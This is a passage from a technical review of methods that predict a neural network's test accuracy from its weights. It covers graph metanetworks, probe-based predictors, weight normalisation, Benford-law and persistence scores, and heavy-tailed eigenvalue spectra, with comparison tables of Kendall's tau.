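An NFN or DWSNet has coefficients for the specific layers of one architecture, so a network with one more layer needs a new predictor. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev et al., 2024) avoids this by turning each network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node labeled with its bias, and each connection becomes an edge labeled with its weight. In a convolutional network, each channel becomes a node.

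A graph neural network then processes the graph in rounds. In each round, a small learned function computes a message for every edge from the edge's weight and the current states of the two nodes it connects. Each node adds up the messages it receives and updates its state. After the last round, the predictor pools the states of all the nodes and predicts the accuracy from the result. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so permutation symmetry holds automatically. Labels on the nodes distinguish the layers and identify each input and output neuron, since the order of those neurons does matter.

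The method, known as Neural Graphs, also has a transformer version, in which the attention between two neurons depends on the weight that connects them. On greyscale CIFAR-10 it has a τ of 0.935, about the same as the NFN's 0.934. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) replaces the fixed graph with one that follows the flow of information as a network processes an input, and gets 0.936. Graphs make the predictor more flexible, but not noticeably more accurate on networks of a single architecture.

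Neither kind of predictor described so far accounts for rescaling symmetry. Tanh neurons have a limited form of it, in which the only possible factor is −1. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) introduced ScaleGMN, a graph network that respects both symmetries. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights are 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller, its state in ScaleGMN is also 10 times larger. A message from that neuron multiplies its state by a representation of the outgoing weight, so the two factors cancel. At the end, ScaleGMN divides each ReLU neuron's state by its length, which removes any remaining factor. For tanh neurons, it applies a small network to the state and to its negative, then adds the results.

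ScaleGMN predicts accuracy only slightly better than the NFN. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 part of the Small CNN Zoo by activation function. On the ReLU networks, ScaleGMN got a τ of 0.928 and the NFN got 0.927. On the tanh networks, they got 0.942 and 0.934. Ordinary training may rarely produce ReLU networks whose weights are scaled unevenly enough to mislead a predictor.

Training the other predictors on randomly rescaled copies made them worse. On the ReLU networks, the NFN's τ fell from 0.927 to 0.891 and the graph network's from 0.901 to 0.886. As with neuron order, building a symmetry into a predictor worked better than training it on examples of the symmetry.

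### Learning from weights without accuracies

All these predictors need networks of known accuracy to learn from. In *Hyper-Representations*, the 2021 paper that also tested layer statistics, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth tried to use networks of unknown accuracy as well. A transformer reads the rows of a network's weight and bias matrices as a sequence and compresses the whole network into a short vector. Training requires no labels and has two goals. The first is to reconstruct the original weights from the vector. The second is to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same network, such as a copy with reordered neurons or some weights erased, and different vectors to different networks. A linear model fitted on networks of known accuracy then predicts accuracy from the vector.

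This training teaches permutation symmetry through examples, so it should have the same weakness as the perceptron trained on reordered copies. Navon and colleagues compared architectures for this kind of training on networks that represent different sine waves. They then used a linear model to predict each wave's frequency and amplitude from the vectors. Its mean squared error was 5.1 on vectors from the transformer of Schürholt and colleagues and 1.4 on vectors from DWSNet. The test did not involve image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about accuracy prediction.

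### Running the network on learned inputs

Another approach predicts accuracy from the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, called probes, instead of from its weights. With 128 probes and ten classes, the predictor receives 1,280 numbers per network. Permutation and rescaling do not change these numbers, so the predictor can be an ordinary perceptron.

*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* first tests a plain version that learns every pixel of every probe directly. On greyscale CIFAR-10, 128 such probes give a τ of 0.936, which matches Neural Graphs. But random synthetic images of overlapping shapes, used as probes without any learning, do about as well. The learned probes look like noise, and the paper attributes their poor performance to overfitting.

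Its own method, ProbeGen, restricts the probes. Each one starts as a list of 32 learned numbers, and a generator shared by all the probes turns the list into an image. The generator is a stack of convolutional layers without activation functions between them. Sharing the generator lets the probes share useful patterns, and the convolutions favour images with local structure. Leaving out the activation functions reduces overfitting, and adding them back makes the predictions worse. ProbeGen's τ on greyscale CIFAR-10 is 0.957. For a batch of 64 networks, it needs 3.4 billion arithmetic operations, against 94.6 billion for Neural Graphs.

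The outputs give some idea of why it works. Accurate networks tend to answer the probes confidently, with most of the probability on one class, while poor networks spread it more evenly. On a zoo of mixed architectures, a predictor that received only the entropy of each answer, which measures this spread, got a τ of 0.877, against 0.932 for full ProbeGen. Much of the signal is thus a general sign of successful training, like the large biases that Unterthiner and colleagues noticed.

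HiddenProbe, which *Finite Probes Suffice* introduced in September 2026, also collects the responses of every filter in every hidden layer to all 128 probes. It pools the responses within each layer in a way that does not depend on the order of the filters, combines the layers with the final outputs, and predicts the accuracy. Permutation symmetry is easier to handle with responses than with weights, because reordering a hidden layer rearranges one set of responses but two weight matrices (the rows of one and the columns of the next). Rescaling symmetry becomes a problem again, however, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies its responses by 10.

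With the same number of parameters as ProbeGen, HiddenProbe reaches a τ of 0.965 on greyscale CIFAR-10. It generally matches or beats ProbeGen while using half as many probes.

### What finitely many probes can determine

*Finite Probes Suffice* also examines how much a limited set of probes can reveal in principle. Its first result applies to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. (More precisely, the output must be an analytic function of the inputs and weights, that is, one that a power series describes around every point.) If such a network has q parameters, almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes identifies its function, meaning that two networks of the same architecture that agree on all the probes agree on every input. For a Small CNN Zoo network, which has 4,970 parameters, that would be 9,941 probes.

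Access to the hidden layers makes far fewer probes sufficient. For almost all settings of a perceptron's weights, one more probe than the width of the widest layer, counting the input, is enough, as long as the activation function is also one-to-one and not a polynomial. The MNIST perceptron with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 512 neurons would need 785 probes instead of about 2.9 million if its activation function were tanh.

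Someone who knows a neuron's response can undo the activation function to recover the weighted sum. The inputs to that sum are the recorded responses of the previous layer, so each probe gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. A neuron with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns, so 785 independent equations determine them.

The argument breaks down for ReLU, because the function replaces all negative sums with zero and the original values are lost. No finite set of probes can identify every ReLU network, even when the network has a single input. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.5 and 1, and consider the network

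f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8).

The network outputs zero everywhere except between 0.6 and 0.8, where it rises to a peak of 0.1 and falls back. Doubling its three output weights raises the peak to 0.2, but both networks output zero on all three probes. Adding more probes doesn't help, since a narrower bump always fits between them. A tanh network cannot produce a bump like this, because its output is analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

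For ReLU networks the paper proves an approximate version. Given enough random probes from a distribution, with high probability any network that agrees with the original on all of them is close to it on average over that distribution. The number of probes required grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, and hidden layers again reduce it. The guarantee covers only inputs like the probes, so agreement on synthetic images is weak evidence of agreement on photographs. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) also notes that probing in general may miss whatever the chosen inputs do not expose.

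These theorems don't explain why HiddenProbe predicts accuracy well. It uses 128 probes, while the output-only result requires thousands, and about half of the zoo's networks use ReLU, which is not smooth. A companion theorem shows that a predictor with enough probes can approximate any continuous property of a smooth network's function. But accuracy is not continuous, since a tiny change in the outputs can change an image's predicted class.

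### Is this still prediction from weights?

*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* likens the two approaches to two ways of analyzing unknown software. NFNs and graph networks correspond to static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, while ProbeGen and HiddenProbe correspond to dynamic analysis, which runs the program and observes what it does.

Formally, probing is prediction from weights. Once the probes are trained and fixed, the prediction depends only on the network, so evaluating a new network requires no real images, labelled or unlabelled.

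Reading a network's weights and running the network are also less distinct than the software comparison suggests. Navon and colleagues prove that a DWSNet can approximate the output of a perceptron on a given input, using only the perceptron's weights. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove that a two-way version of ScaleGMN can do the same in as many rounds as the network has layers. Either predictor could therefore learn to probe a network within its own computation. Conversely, enough hidden responses determine the weights of a tanh perceptron, as the equations above show.

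ProbeGen needs only a network's outputs, so it can assess a model whose weights are secret, such as one offered through an online service. But it requires each output to mean the same thing in every network. If one network lists cats first and another lists trucks first, their responses are not comparable. Probing also contributes little to the original aim of Unterthiner and colleagues, which was to learn what training does to weights. A high τ for ProbeGen shows that a network's responses to odd images are informative about its accuracy, but not which weights are responsible.

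### The gain over 56 statistics

The table lists Kendall's τ on the Small CNN Zoo. *Finite Probes Suffice* collected most of the values from earlier papers. All the image sets are in greyscale. A dash marks a missing value.

| Predictor | What it uses | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perceptron | All weights as a list | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.809 |
| StatNN | 56 statistics | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.843 |
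| NFN | All weights | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.931 |
| Neural Graphs (transformer) | All weights | – | – | 0.935 | 0.872 |
| ScaleGMN | All weights | – | – | 0.941 | – |
| Plain probing | Outputs for 128 probes | – | – | 0.936 | – |
| ProbeGen | Outputs for 128 probes | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.873 |
| HiddenProbe | Outputs and hidden layers | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.957 |

The SVHN column is less reliable than the others. The NFN's 0.931 is far above the scores of the other weight-based predictors, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues got only 0.864 and 0.859 when they tested the same NFN on the ReLU and tanh networks separately. One possible cause is how ties are handled, since the SVHN networks that always predict the most common label have the same accuracy and therefore no correct order.

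On the other three datasets, StatNN puts about 4% of pairs in the wrong order. The NFN, which reads all the weights, gets about 3% wrong, a fifth to a quarter fewer than StatNN. HiddenProbe, which probes the network with access to its hidden layers, gets about 2% wrong, at least half fewer than StatNN.

Even the NFN's modest lead is uncertain on CIFAR-10. Unterthiner and colleagues reported a τ of 0.93 for their own predictor, StatNN, but later papers put it at about 0.914. The difference may come from tuning, since the original study tried 1,000 configurations for each predictor, or from a different selection of networks. If 0.93 is the fairer figure, the equivariant layers add almost nothing on this dataset, though the probing methods still lead.

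StatNN's τ of 0.914 on CIFAR-10 corresponds roughly to a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, according to the formula that links τ to the size of the errors. This is close to the estimate from R². The NFN's error would be about 1.2 points, ProbeGen's 0.8 and HiddenProbe's 0.7. For a network with 40% accuracy, an ordinary test would need about 900 labelled images to match StatNN and about 5,500 to match HiddenProbe. These comparisons hold only for new networks from the same zoo.

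There is little room for further improvement on this benchmark. The measured accuracy of a network with 40% accuracy on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. If these errors were independent between networks, a predictor that output every network's true accuracy would get a τ of only about 0.97. The actual limit is somewhat higher because the networks share their test images, but HiddenProbe's 0.965 is already close to it.

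## What remains when the weights are normalised?

In the Small CNN Zoo, where all networks share one architecture, weight size is a good guide to test accuracy. In more mixed collections, weight size depends on many things that have little to do with accuracy. Common initialisation schemes draw smaller random weights for layers with more inputs, so wider networks start with smaller weights. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, shrinks them throughout training. Rescaling symmetry lets a layer of a ReLU network take any scale without changing the outputs. Even within the zoo, the standard deviation of the initial weights varied by a factor of 22. Researchers comparing different networks therefore often divide out the scale and study what is left.

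### Three ways to divide out the scale

The table shows three invented layers with ten weights each. The second layer's weights are ten times those of the first. The third has the same variance as the first, but two large weights account for all of it.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ±0.2, ±0.1 (twice), four zeros | ±2, ±1 (twice), four zeros | ±0.245, eight zeros |
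| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Divided by standard deviation | ±1.83, ±0.91, 0 | ±1.83, ±0.91, 0 | ±2.24, 0 |
| Divided by largest absolute value | ±1, ±0.5, 0 | ±1, ±0.5, 0 | ±1, 0 |
| Divided by Frobenius norm | ±0.58, ±0.29, 0 | ±0.58, ±0.29, 0 | ±0.71, 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Each division gives layers 1 and 2 the same normalised histogram. The three methods differ in what else they keep.

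Dividing by the standard deviation gives every layer the same spread, so only the shape of the distribution remains. Dividing by the largest absolute value puts all weights between −1 and 1, but a single outlier then sets the scale. The result also depends on layer size, because larger layers tend to contain more extreme weights. If the weights are Gaussian, the largest absolute value is typically 3.8 standard deviations among 5,120 weights and 4.8 among 401,408, so the larger layer looks narrower after the division. Dividing by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, leaves a layer of N weights with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, which again depends on layer size.

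Excess kurtosis, a common measure of shape, is calculated by subtracting the mean from the weights, dividing by their standard deviation, averaging the fourth powers, and subtracting 3, which is the average for a Gaussian distribution. For layer 1 this is (2 × 1.83⁴ + 4 × 0.91⁴)/10 − 3 = −0.5, and for layer 3 it is (2 × 2.24⁴)/10 − 3 = 2. Positive values mean that rare, large weights make up more of the variance than in a Gaussian distribution.

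The weights of real networks can be close to Gaussian. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reports kurtosis between 2.85 and 3.20 for layers of ConvNeXt-xlarge, a large convolutional network, where a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. But these values were calculated after removing weights smaller than 0.001 and weights beyond three standard deviations, which affect kurtosis most. A Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations has a kurtosis of 2.83, so the remaining weights still have slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian cut off at the same point.

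Dividing a layer's weights by one number does not completely remove rescaling symmetry, because each ReLU neuron can be rescaled by its own factor. In the two-neuron network used earlier, changing the first neuron's incoming weights from (1, 2) to (10, 20) and its outgoing weight from 4 to 0.4 leaves the output for the input (1, 1) at 22. But the layer's weights change from 1, 2, 3 and −1 to 10, 20, 3 and −1, and dividing by a single number cannot turn one set into the other. Shape measures therefore do not change when whole layers are rescaled, but they can change when individual neurons are.

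Normalising can also make the outputs of different networks easier to compare. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) describes three-layer convolutional networks that all classified their CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but had different test errors because they were initialised differently. After each layer was divided by its Frobenius norm, the networks' test losses plotted against their training losses lay along a straight line of slope 1. The normalised weights evidently still differed in ways that affected the test loss. However, the training loss isn't a weight-only score, because computing it requires running the networks on training images.

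### A descriptor for networks of any architecture

*Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) compares 13,000 convolutional networks with many different architectures. It puts all of a network's parameters into one list, in layer order, cuts the list into 32 stretches of equal length, and computes a 32-bin histogram for each stretch. Every network, whatever its size, becomes a 32 × 32 grid with one row per stretch. Reordering neurons can move some weights into a neighbouring stretch, so the descriptor is only approximately invariant to permutation.

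The histograms contain the share of weights in each bin instead of the count, which removes the effect of the number of weights but not of their scale. The bins run from −5 to 5 for every network, so each is about 0.31 wide. All the weights of layers 1 and 3 in the table would fall into the two bins next to zero, while those of layer 2 would spread over five bins. The descriptor can therefore separate two layers whose weight distributions have the same shape but different scales, though it captures little of the shape when the weights are small.

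The 13,000 networks come from the group's 2020 study of training settings and cover MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of colour photographs. The group first tested whether a linear classifier could identify the training settings of 2,448 networks, leaving out failed runs. The descriptors worked clearly better overall than a resampled list of the raw weights, their principal components, random projections, or 16 statistics of the whole network.

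They drew a map of all the networks using UMAP, an algorithm that places items with similar descriptors close together on a plane, but did not fit a predictor of accuracy. They coloured the map by test accuracy, rescaled so that the worst network on each dataset gets 0% and the best 100%. Then they selected six regions by hand, with 2,147 networks in total. The regions' average rescaled accuracies were 2.4, 10.8, 48.2, 80.5, 87.7 and 91.9%.

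Weight distributions thus carry some information about accuracy even across architectures, but much of it may come from the training settings. The networks in the two worst regions all started from constant weights, which usually ruins training. Networks with similar descriptors can also differ greatly in accuracy. In the 87.7% region, Eilertsen and colleagues found two MNIST networks with close descriptors but test accuracies of 99.0% and 19.6%.

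### The first digits of the weights

Benford's law describes the leading digits of many natural collections of numbers, such as the areas of lakes. The digit d comes first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. Sahu, Java and colleagues (2021) proposed a score called MLH in *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law*. They count how often each digit comes first among a network's weights, leaving out biases and other parameters that are initialised to a constant. The score is the Pearson correlation between these nine frequencies and Benford's probabilities, so a perfect match gives 1.

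To test it, they trained 100 small convolutional networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and recorded MLH and accuracy throughout training. The Spearman correlation with accuracy on the other 10% was 0.583 for MLH and 0.214 for training accuracy. A regression on both reached 0.774. Since the data combine snapshots from different stages of training, MLH's correlation with accuracy may only reflect how far each run had progressed.

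A measure that follows the course of a run is enough for early stopping, which means ending training before the network overfits. The usual method sets aside validation images and ends training when accuracy on them stops improving. Sahu and colleagues instead trained on all the images and stopped when MLH stopped improving. Their average test accuracy over 100 runs was 58.97%. The best average with a validation set, which held 2.5% of the images, was 58.04%. Smaller sets gave noisy signals and larger ones took away too much training data, so accuracy fell to 53.9% and 55.5% at the two extremes.

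The difference of 0.9 points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But there was no comparison with stopping after a fixed number of steps, which also needs no validation set once a suitable number is known.

MLH varies within a narrow range, from 0.946 to 0.9999 across the training runs on colour images. A ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, scores above 0.99 even with random weights.

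MLH also depends on scale more than it appears to. Sahu and colleagues rely on Benford's law still holding after multiplication by any constant, but this is guaranteed only for collections that follow the law exactly. Multiplying by 10 never changes a leading digit, but multiplying by 2 does. For purely Gaussian weights, MLH is about 0.95 at a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.99 at 0.2 and 0.95 again at 1. A change of scale alone can therefore move MLH across much of the range seen in training.

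This may explain an observation that Sahu and colleagues interpret through thermodynamics. MLH rose and fell periodically during the training of DenseNet-121, a larger network that never clearly overfitted. They found a similar pattern in simulated gas particle energies as the temperature changed. Temperature sets the scale of the energies in that simulation, so the simpler reading is that the scale of the weights drifted during training and MLH rose and fell with it.

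### Do accurate networks share a shape?

The most direct study of this question is *On Learnable Parameters of Optimal and Suboptimal Deep Learning Models* by Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024). They trained multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and vision transformers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The perceptrons had two hidden layers, with between 5 and 200 neurons each (up to 1,000 for CIFAR-10). The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer of varying size, and the transformers had one encoder with 2 to 16 attention heads. They trained every network for 20 epochs with Adam, with 1,000 runs each for the perceptrons and convolutional networks and 30 for the transformers.

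Zheng and colleagues sorted the networks into groups of low, middle and high accuracy and plotted normalised weight histograms for each. The histograms for the high-accuracy networks had a clear peak near zero, while the others were flatter. The weights of accurate networks also had lower standard deviations. The researchers report these patterns for all three designs.

The peak near zero is weak evidence about the shape of the weight distribution. Normalising a histogram makes its area 1, but unless the weights are also divided by their standard deviation, a narrower distribution has a higher peak. A Gaussian with a tenth of the standard deviation has a peak ten times as high. The peak may therefore just reflect the low standard deviation. Network width is another likely cause, since the larger networks probably had both higher accuracy and smaller weights.

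The accuracies also seem to be for training images, since the best group of convolutional networks has a median of 99.95% on Fashion-MNIST, and much larger networks do not reach that accuracy on test images. If so, the study shows how weights relate to fitting the training data. It also gives no correlation or prediction error to compare with the τ values of trained predictors.

By contrast, a smaller study, *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020), found that good test accuracy was not confined to a particular range of the mean or standard deviation of all the weights. It plotted both statistics for collections of small perceptrons and convolutional networks that differed in their random seeds.

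Another score, neural persistence, starts by dividing the weights by the largest weight in the network. It then treats each layer as a graph in which each weight links an input neuron to an output neuron, and keeps only the strongest links needed to connect all the neurons. The score is higher when these links are weak compared with the largest weight. *Neural Persistence* (2018) uses the score for early stopping without validation data, but warns that it is unreliable when the network cannot learn the dataset.

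*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen et al., 2023) found that the neural persistence score contains little information beyond the variance of the weights. In linear classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, the logarithm of the weight variance explained about 99% of the variation in the score. In the later layers of deeper perceptrons, the position of the large weights made no relevant difference, so the score was roughly equivalent to the variance.

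Little work from 2025 and 2026 relates the normalised distribution of individual weights to the test accuracy of image classifiers. The closest studies examine language models or changes during training.

Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted a Weibull distribution, which has a scale and a shape parameter, to the absolute weights of 12 language models. The fit uses the middle 80% of the weights in each matrix. Random Gaussian weights give a shape of about 1.20 whatever their standard deviation. After training, the median shape for each model's perceptron layers was between 1.186 and 1.204, although the scale varied more than tenfold between models and layers. Only the attention query and key matrices departed consistently from the value for random weights. Ding does not offer either parameter as a predictor of performance.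 If vision transformers behave similarly, the bulk of the normalised histogram can reveal little about accuracy, and any signal must come from the extreme weights or the attention matrices.

Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, used a shape measure for prediction, but applied it to weight changes instead of the weights themselves. They took the logarithm of the ratio between each weight's values in consecutive epochs, which does not depend on the scale of the weights, and estimated how heavy the tails of these changes were. For convolutional networks, the Kendall's τ between this measure and the generalisation gap was 0.680 on CIFAR-10, 0.672 on SVHN and 0.551 on MNIST. For the ordinary norm of the weights, τ was −0.419, −0.200 and −0.307. The method needs checkpoints from training, which developers seldom release,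 and it predicts the gap, not the test accuracy.

### The signal in the scale

Normalising the weights can discard information needed to predict accuracy, because within one family of runs, networks with small weights have often learned little. Standardising each group of weights in the Small CNN Zoo and refitting the boosted trees would test directly how much is lost. The mean and variance would then be the same for every network, leaving 40 of the 56 statistics to predict from. None of these studies ran that test.

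Whether the scale of the weights helps depends on which networks are compared. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) examines about 150 networks from a prediction contest. It finds that a measure of scale did well across networks of different depths but poorly among networks of equal depth, where a measure of spectral shape did better.

A histogram also discards the arrangement of the weights, which can matter more than the histogram's shape. *Layer rotation* (2018) measures how far each layer's weight vector has turned since initialisation, as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the initial and final weights. Multiplying either set of weights by a positive constant does not change this value. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) compares networks on five tasks that all reached about 100% training accuracy but differed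 by up to 30 points in test accuracy. Larger rotations went with better test accuracy, and in the best networks nearly all layers had a value of 1, meaning the final weights were at right angles to the initial ones. Computing the rotation requires the initial weights, which are rarely released with a network.

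## What is a heavy-tailed weight spectrum, and how is it measured?

The spectrum of a weight matrix, unlike layer rotation, can be computed from the final weights alone, and it still reflects part of their arrangement. Since 2018, Charles Martin, a consultant, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at Berkeley, have developed a family of scores based on the largest eigenvalues in the spectrum. Their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, computes the scores for a trained network.

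### From a matrix to its spectrum

The first matrix of the two-neuron network used earlier has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two columns of W. The first column with itself gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, the second with itself gives 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5, and the two together give 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1. WᵀW therefore has rows (10, −1) and (−1, 5). Its eigenvalues solve (10 − λ)(5 − λ) − 1 = 0, which gives 10.19 and 4.81. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the squared weights, here 15.

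Each eigenvalue belongs to a direction in the space of inputs. The layer's weighted sums stretch an input in that direction by a factor equal to the square root of the eigenvalue. Here the two factors are 3.19 and 2.19. If we swap the two weights in the second row, so that it becomes (−1, 3), the histogram of the weights stays the same, but the eigenvalues become 13.09 and 1.91, so the layer now stretches one direction much more than the other. But reordering the columns, as in Kumar and Najan's experiment, does not change the spectrum.

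Real layers have many more eigenvalues. Researchers orient the matrix so that it has at least as many rows (N) as columns (M), which gives M eigenvalues, and plot their density as a histogram. The MNIST perceptron's first layer, with 512 neurons and 784 inputs, has 512 eigenvalues. Researchers leave biases out of this analysis, although they were informative in the Small CNN Zoo.

### The spectrum of an untrained layer

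If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the density of the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N approaches a fixed curve as the matrix grows. This is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which Martin and Mahoney use as their picture of an untrained layer in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With Q = N/M, the curve lies entirely between two edges:

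λ⁻ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ⁺ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)².

Between the edges, the density at λ is Q√((λ⁺ − λ)(λ − λ⁻)) / (2πσ²λ). The range of eigenvalues narrows as the matrix becomes more elongated. For σ² = 1, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4 for a square layer, between 0.31 and 2.08 for a 512 × 100 layer, and between 0.74 and 1.30 for a 512 × 10 layer.

The upper edge is sharp even for matrices of ordinary size. The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix typically differs from it by an amount of order M^(−2/3), about 0.02 for a layer with 400 eigenvalues. An eigenvalue far above the edge is therefore strong evidence that training has put structure into the matrix. This can be checked by shuffling all the weights within the matrix, which keeps their histogram but destroys their arrangement. The spectrum then returns to the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

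### Convolutional layers

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) describe three ways to turn the four-dimensional array of a convolutional layer's weights into matrices. The first makes a separate matrix of input channels by output channels for each position in the filter grid. The second stacks these matrices into a single tall one. The third uses a Fourier transform, which is mathematically sound but takes a lot of computation. They chose the first, which is the fastest and easiest to reproduce.

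The choice of reshaping affects the number of eigenvalues and the shape of the matrix. The second layer of a network in the Small CNN Zoo has 16 filters, 16 input channels and a 3 × 3 grid. Treating each grid position separately gives nine 16 × 16 matrices with 16 eigenvalues each, and random weights would put the edges of each spectrum at 0 and 4. Stacking them gives one 144 × 16 matrix with 16 eigenvalues and random edges at 0.44 and 1.78. The same weights can therefore look more or less heavy-tailed depending on the reshaping, so spectral scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies reshaped the layers the same way.

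### From outliers to a heavy tail

In the 2018 preprint, Martin and Mahoney treat a trained layer as a random matrix plus a signal learned from the data. If the layer is N × M and its random entries have variance σ² = 1, a signal with a single direction produces an outlier eigenvalue only when its singular value exceeds (NM)^(1/4). This threshold is about 22.6 for a 512 × 512 layer. A signal twice that size produces an eigenvalue of 6.25, well above the random edge of 4. Signals below the threshold do not visibly change the spectrum, so a layer may have learned something even if its spectrum looks random.

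They sort spectra into five stages plus a degenerate case, rank collapse, which they attribute to excessive regularisation. To demonstrate the stages, they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update). The table describes the spectrum at each stage and gives the batch sizes at which that stage appeared in the first dense layer, which has a 4,096 × 384 weight matrix.

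| Stage | What the spectrum looks like | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur curve fits all of it | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | Some extra eigenvalues at or just above the upper edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | A random-looking bulk and a few eigenvalues far above it | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs as the bulk spreads towards the outliers | Below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | No Marchenko–Pastur curve fits, and there is no clear gap between bulk and outliers | 2 |
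| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | – |

Test accuracy rose as the batch size decreased, which first suggested that the stage might be related to the network's quality. However, not every network goes through the stages in the same way. With a batch size of 16, the same layer developed its outliers within a few epochs and then changed little.

Sorting spectra into stages also takes some judgement. For one layer, Martin and Mahoney could justify either 9 or 18 outliers, depending on where they placed the edge of the bulk.

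Whether a network has a heavy-tailed weight spectrum depends strongly on its size. In LeNet5, a small convolutional network that reached 99.25% test accuracy on MNIST, the first dense layer had a Marchenko–Pastur bulk that ended at about 3.5, with a few outliers between 5 and 25. The dense layers of AlexNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, had no visible bulk edge. Most networks in this field's small test collections probably resemble LeNet5 more than AlexNet, so they may have no heavy tail to measure.

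A distribution has a heavy tail if its density falls off more slowly than an exponential. The standard example is a power law, where the density of large values is proportional to λ^(−α). With α = 2, one in ten of the tail eigenvalues is more than ten times the lower cut-off where the tail begins, compared with one in a thousand with α = 4.

In modern networks, the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed but the individual weights are not, as Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. This agrees with Ding's finding that most weight matrices in language models have a nearly Gaussian bulk. The heavy tail must therefore come from correlations between the weights, and there are competing theories of how these correlations arise.

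### Fitting the exponent

Suppose that the tail begins at a cut-off λ_min and contains n eigenvalues λᵢ. If they follow a power law, each has the density

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) × (λ/λ_min)^(−α).

The usual estimate is the α that makes the observed eigenvalues most likely. Taking logarithms, adding up over the tail and setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), and hence

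α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

For a tail of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 with the cut-off at 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, which add up to 3.99. The estimate is 1 + 5/3.99, or about 2.25.

The fitted α depends on the cut-off. If the tail starts at 1.5 instead, the four remaining eigenvalues give α = 2.69, and if it starts at 2, the last three give 2.99. WeightWatcher fits α at each candidate cut-off and automatically chooses the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between the share of tail eigenvalues below any given value and the share that the fitted law predicts.

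Mason-Williams and colleagues write the estimate without the 1, which would give 1.25 for the example. That result is the exponent for the share of eigenvalues above a given value, while α is the exponent for their density. The paper's measured values are on the usual scale because they come from WeightWatcher.

*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hill estimator, which keeps the added 1 but does not count the cut-off eigenvalue. The example then gives 2.00, because the count is the four eigenvalues above the cut-off instead of all five in the tail. The difference is negligible for a tail of several hundred eigenvalues.

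### Scores built on the fit

WeightWatcher's main scores combine α with older measures of matrix size. The table shows each score for a layer whose only eigenvalues are the five above, before and after multiplying all its weights by 10. Logarithms are base 10, following Martin and Mahoney.

| Score | Formula for one layer | Example | Weights × 10 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min) | 2.25 | 2.25 | Shape |
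| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ_max | 2.25 | 2.25 | Shape |
| Log spectral norm | log λ_max | 0.78 | 2.78 | Scale |
| Log Frobenius norm | log Σλᵢ | 1.13 | 3.13 | Scale |
| Weighted α | α log λ_max | 1.75 | 6.26 | Scale |
| Log α-norm | log Σλᵢ^α | 1.89 | 6.39 | Scale |

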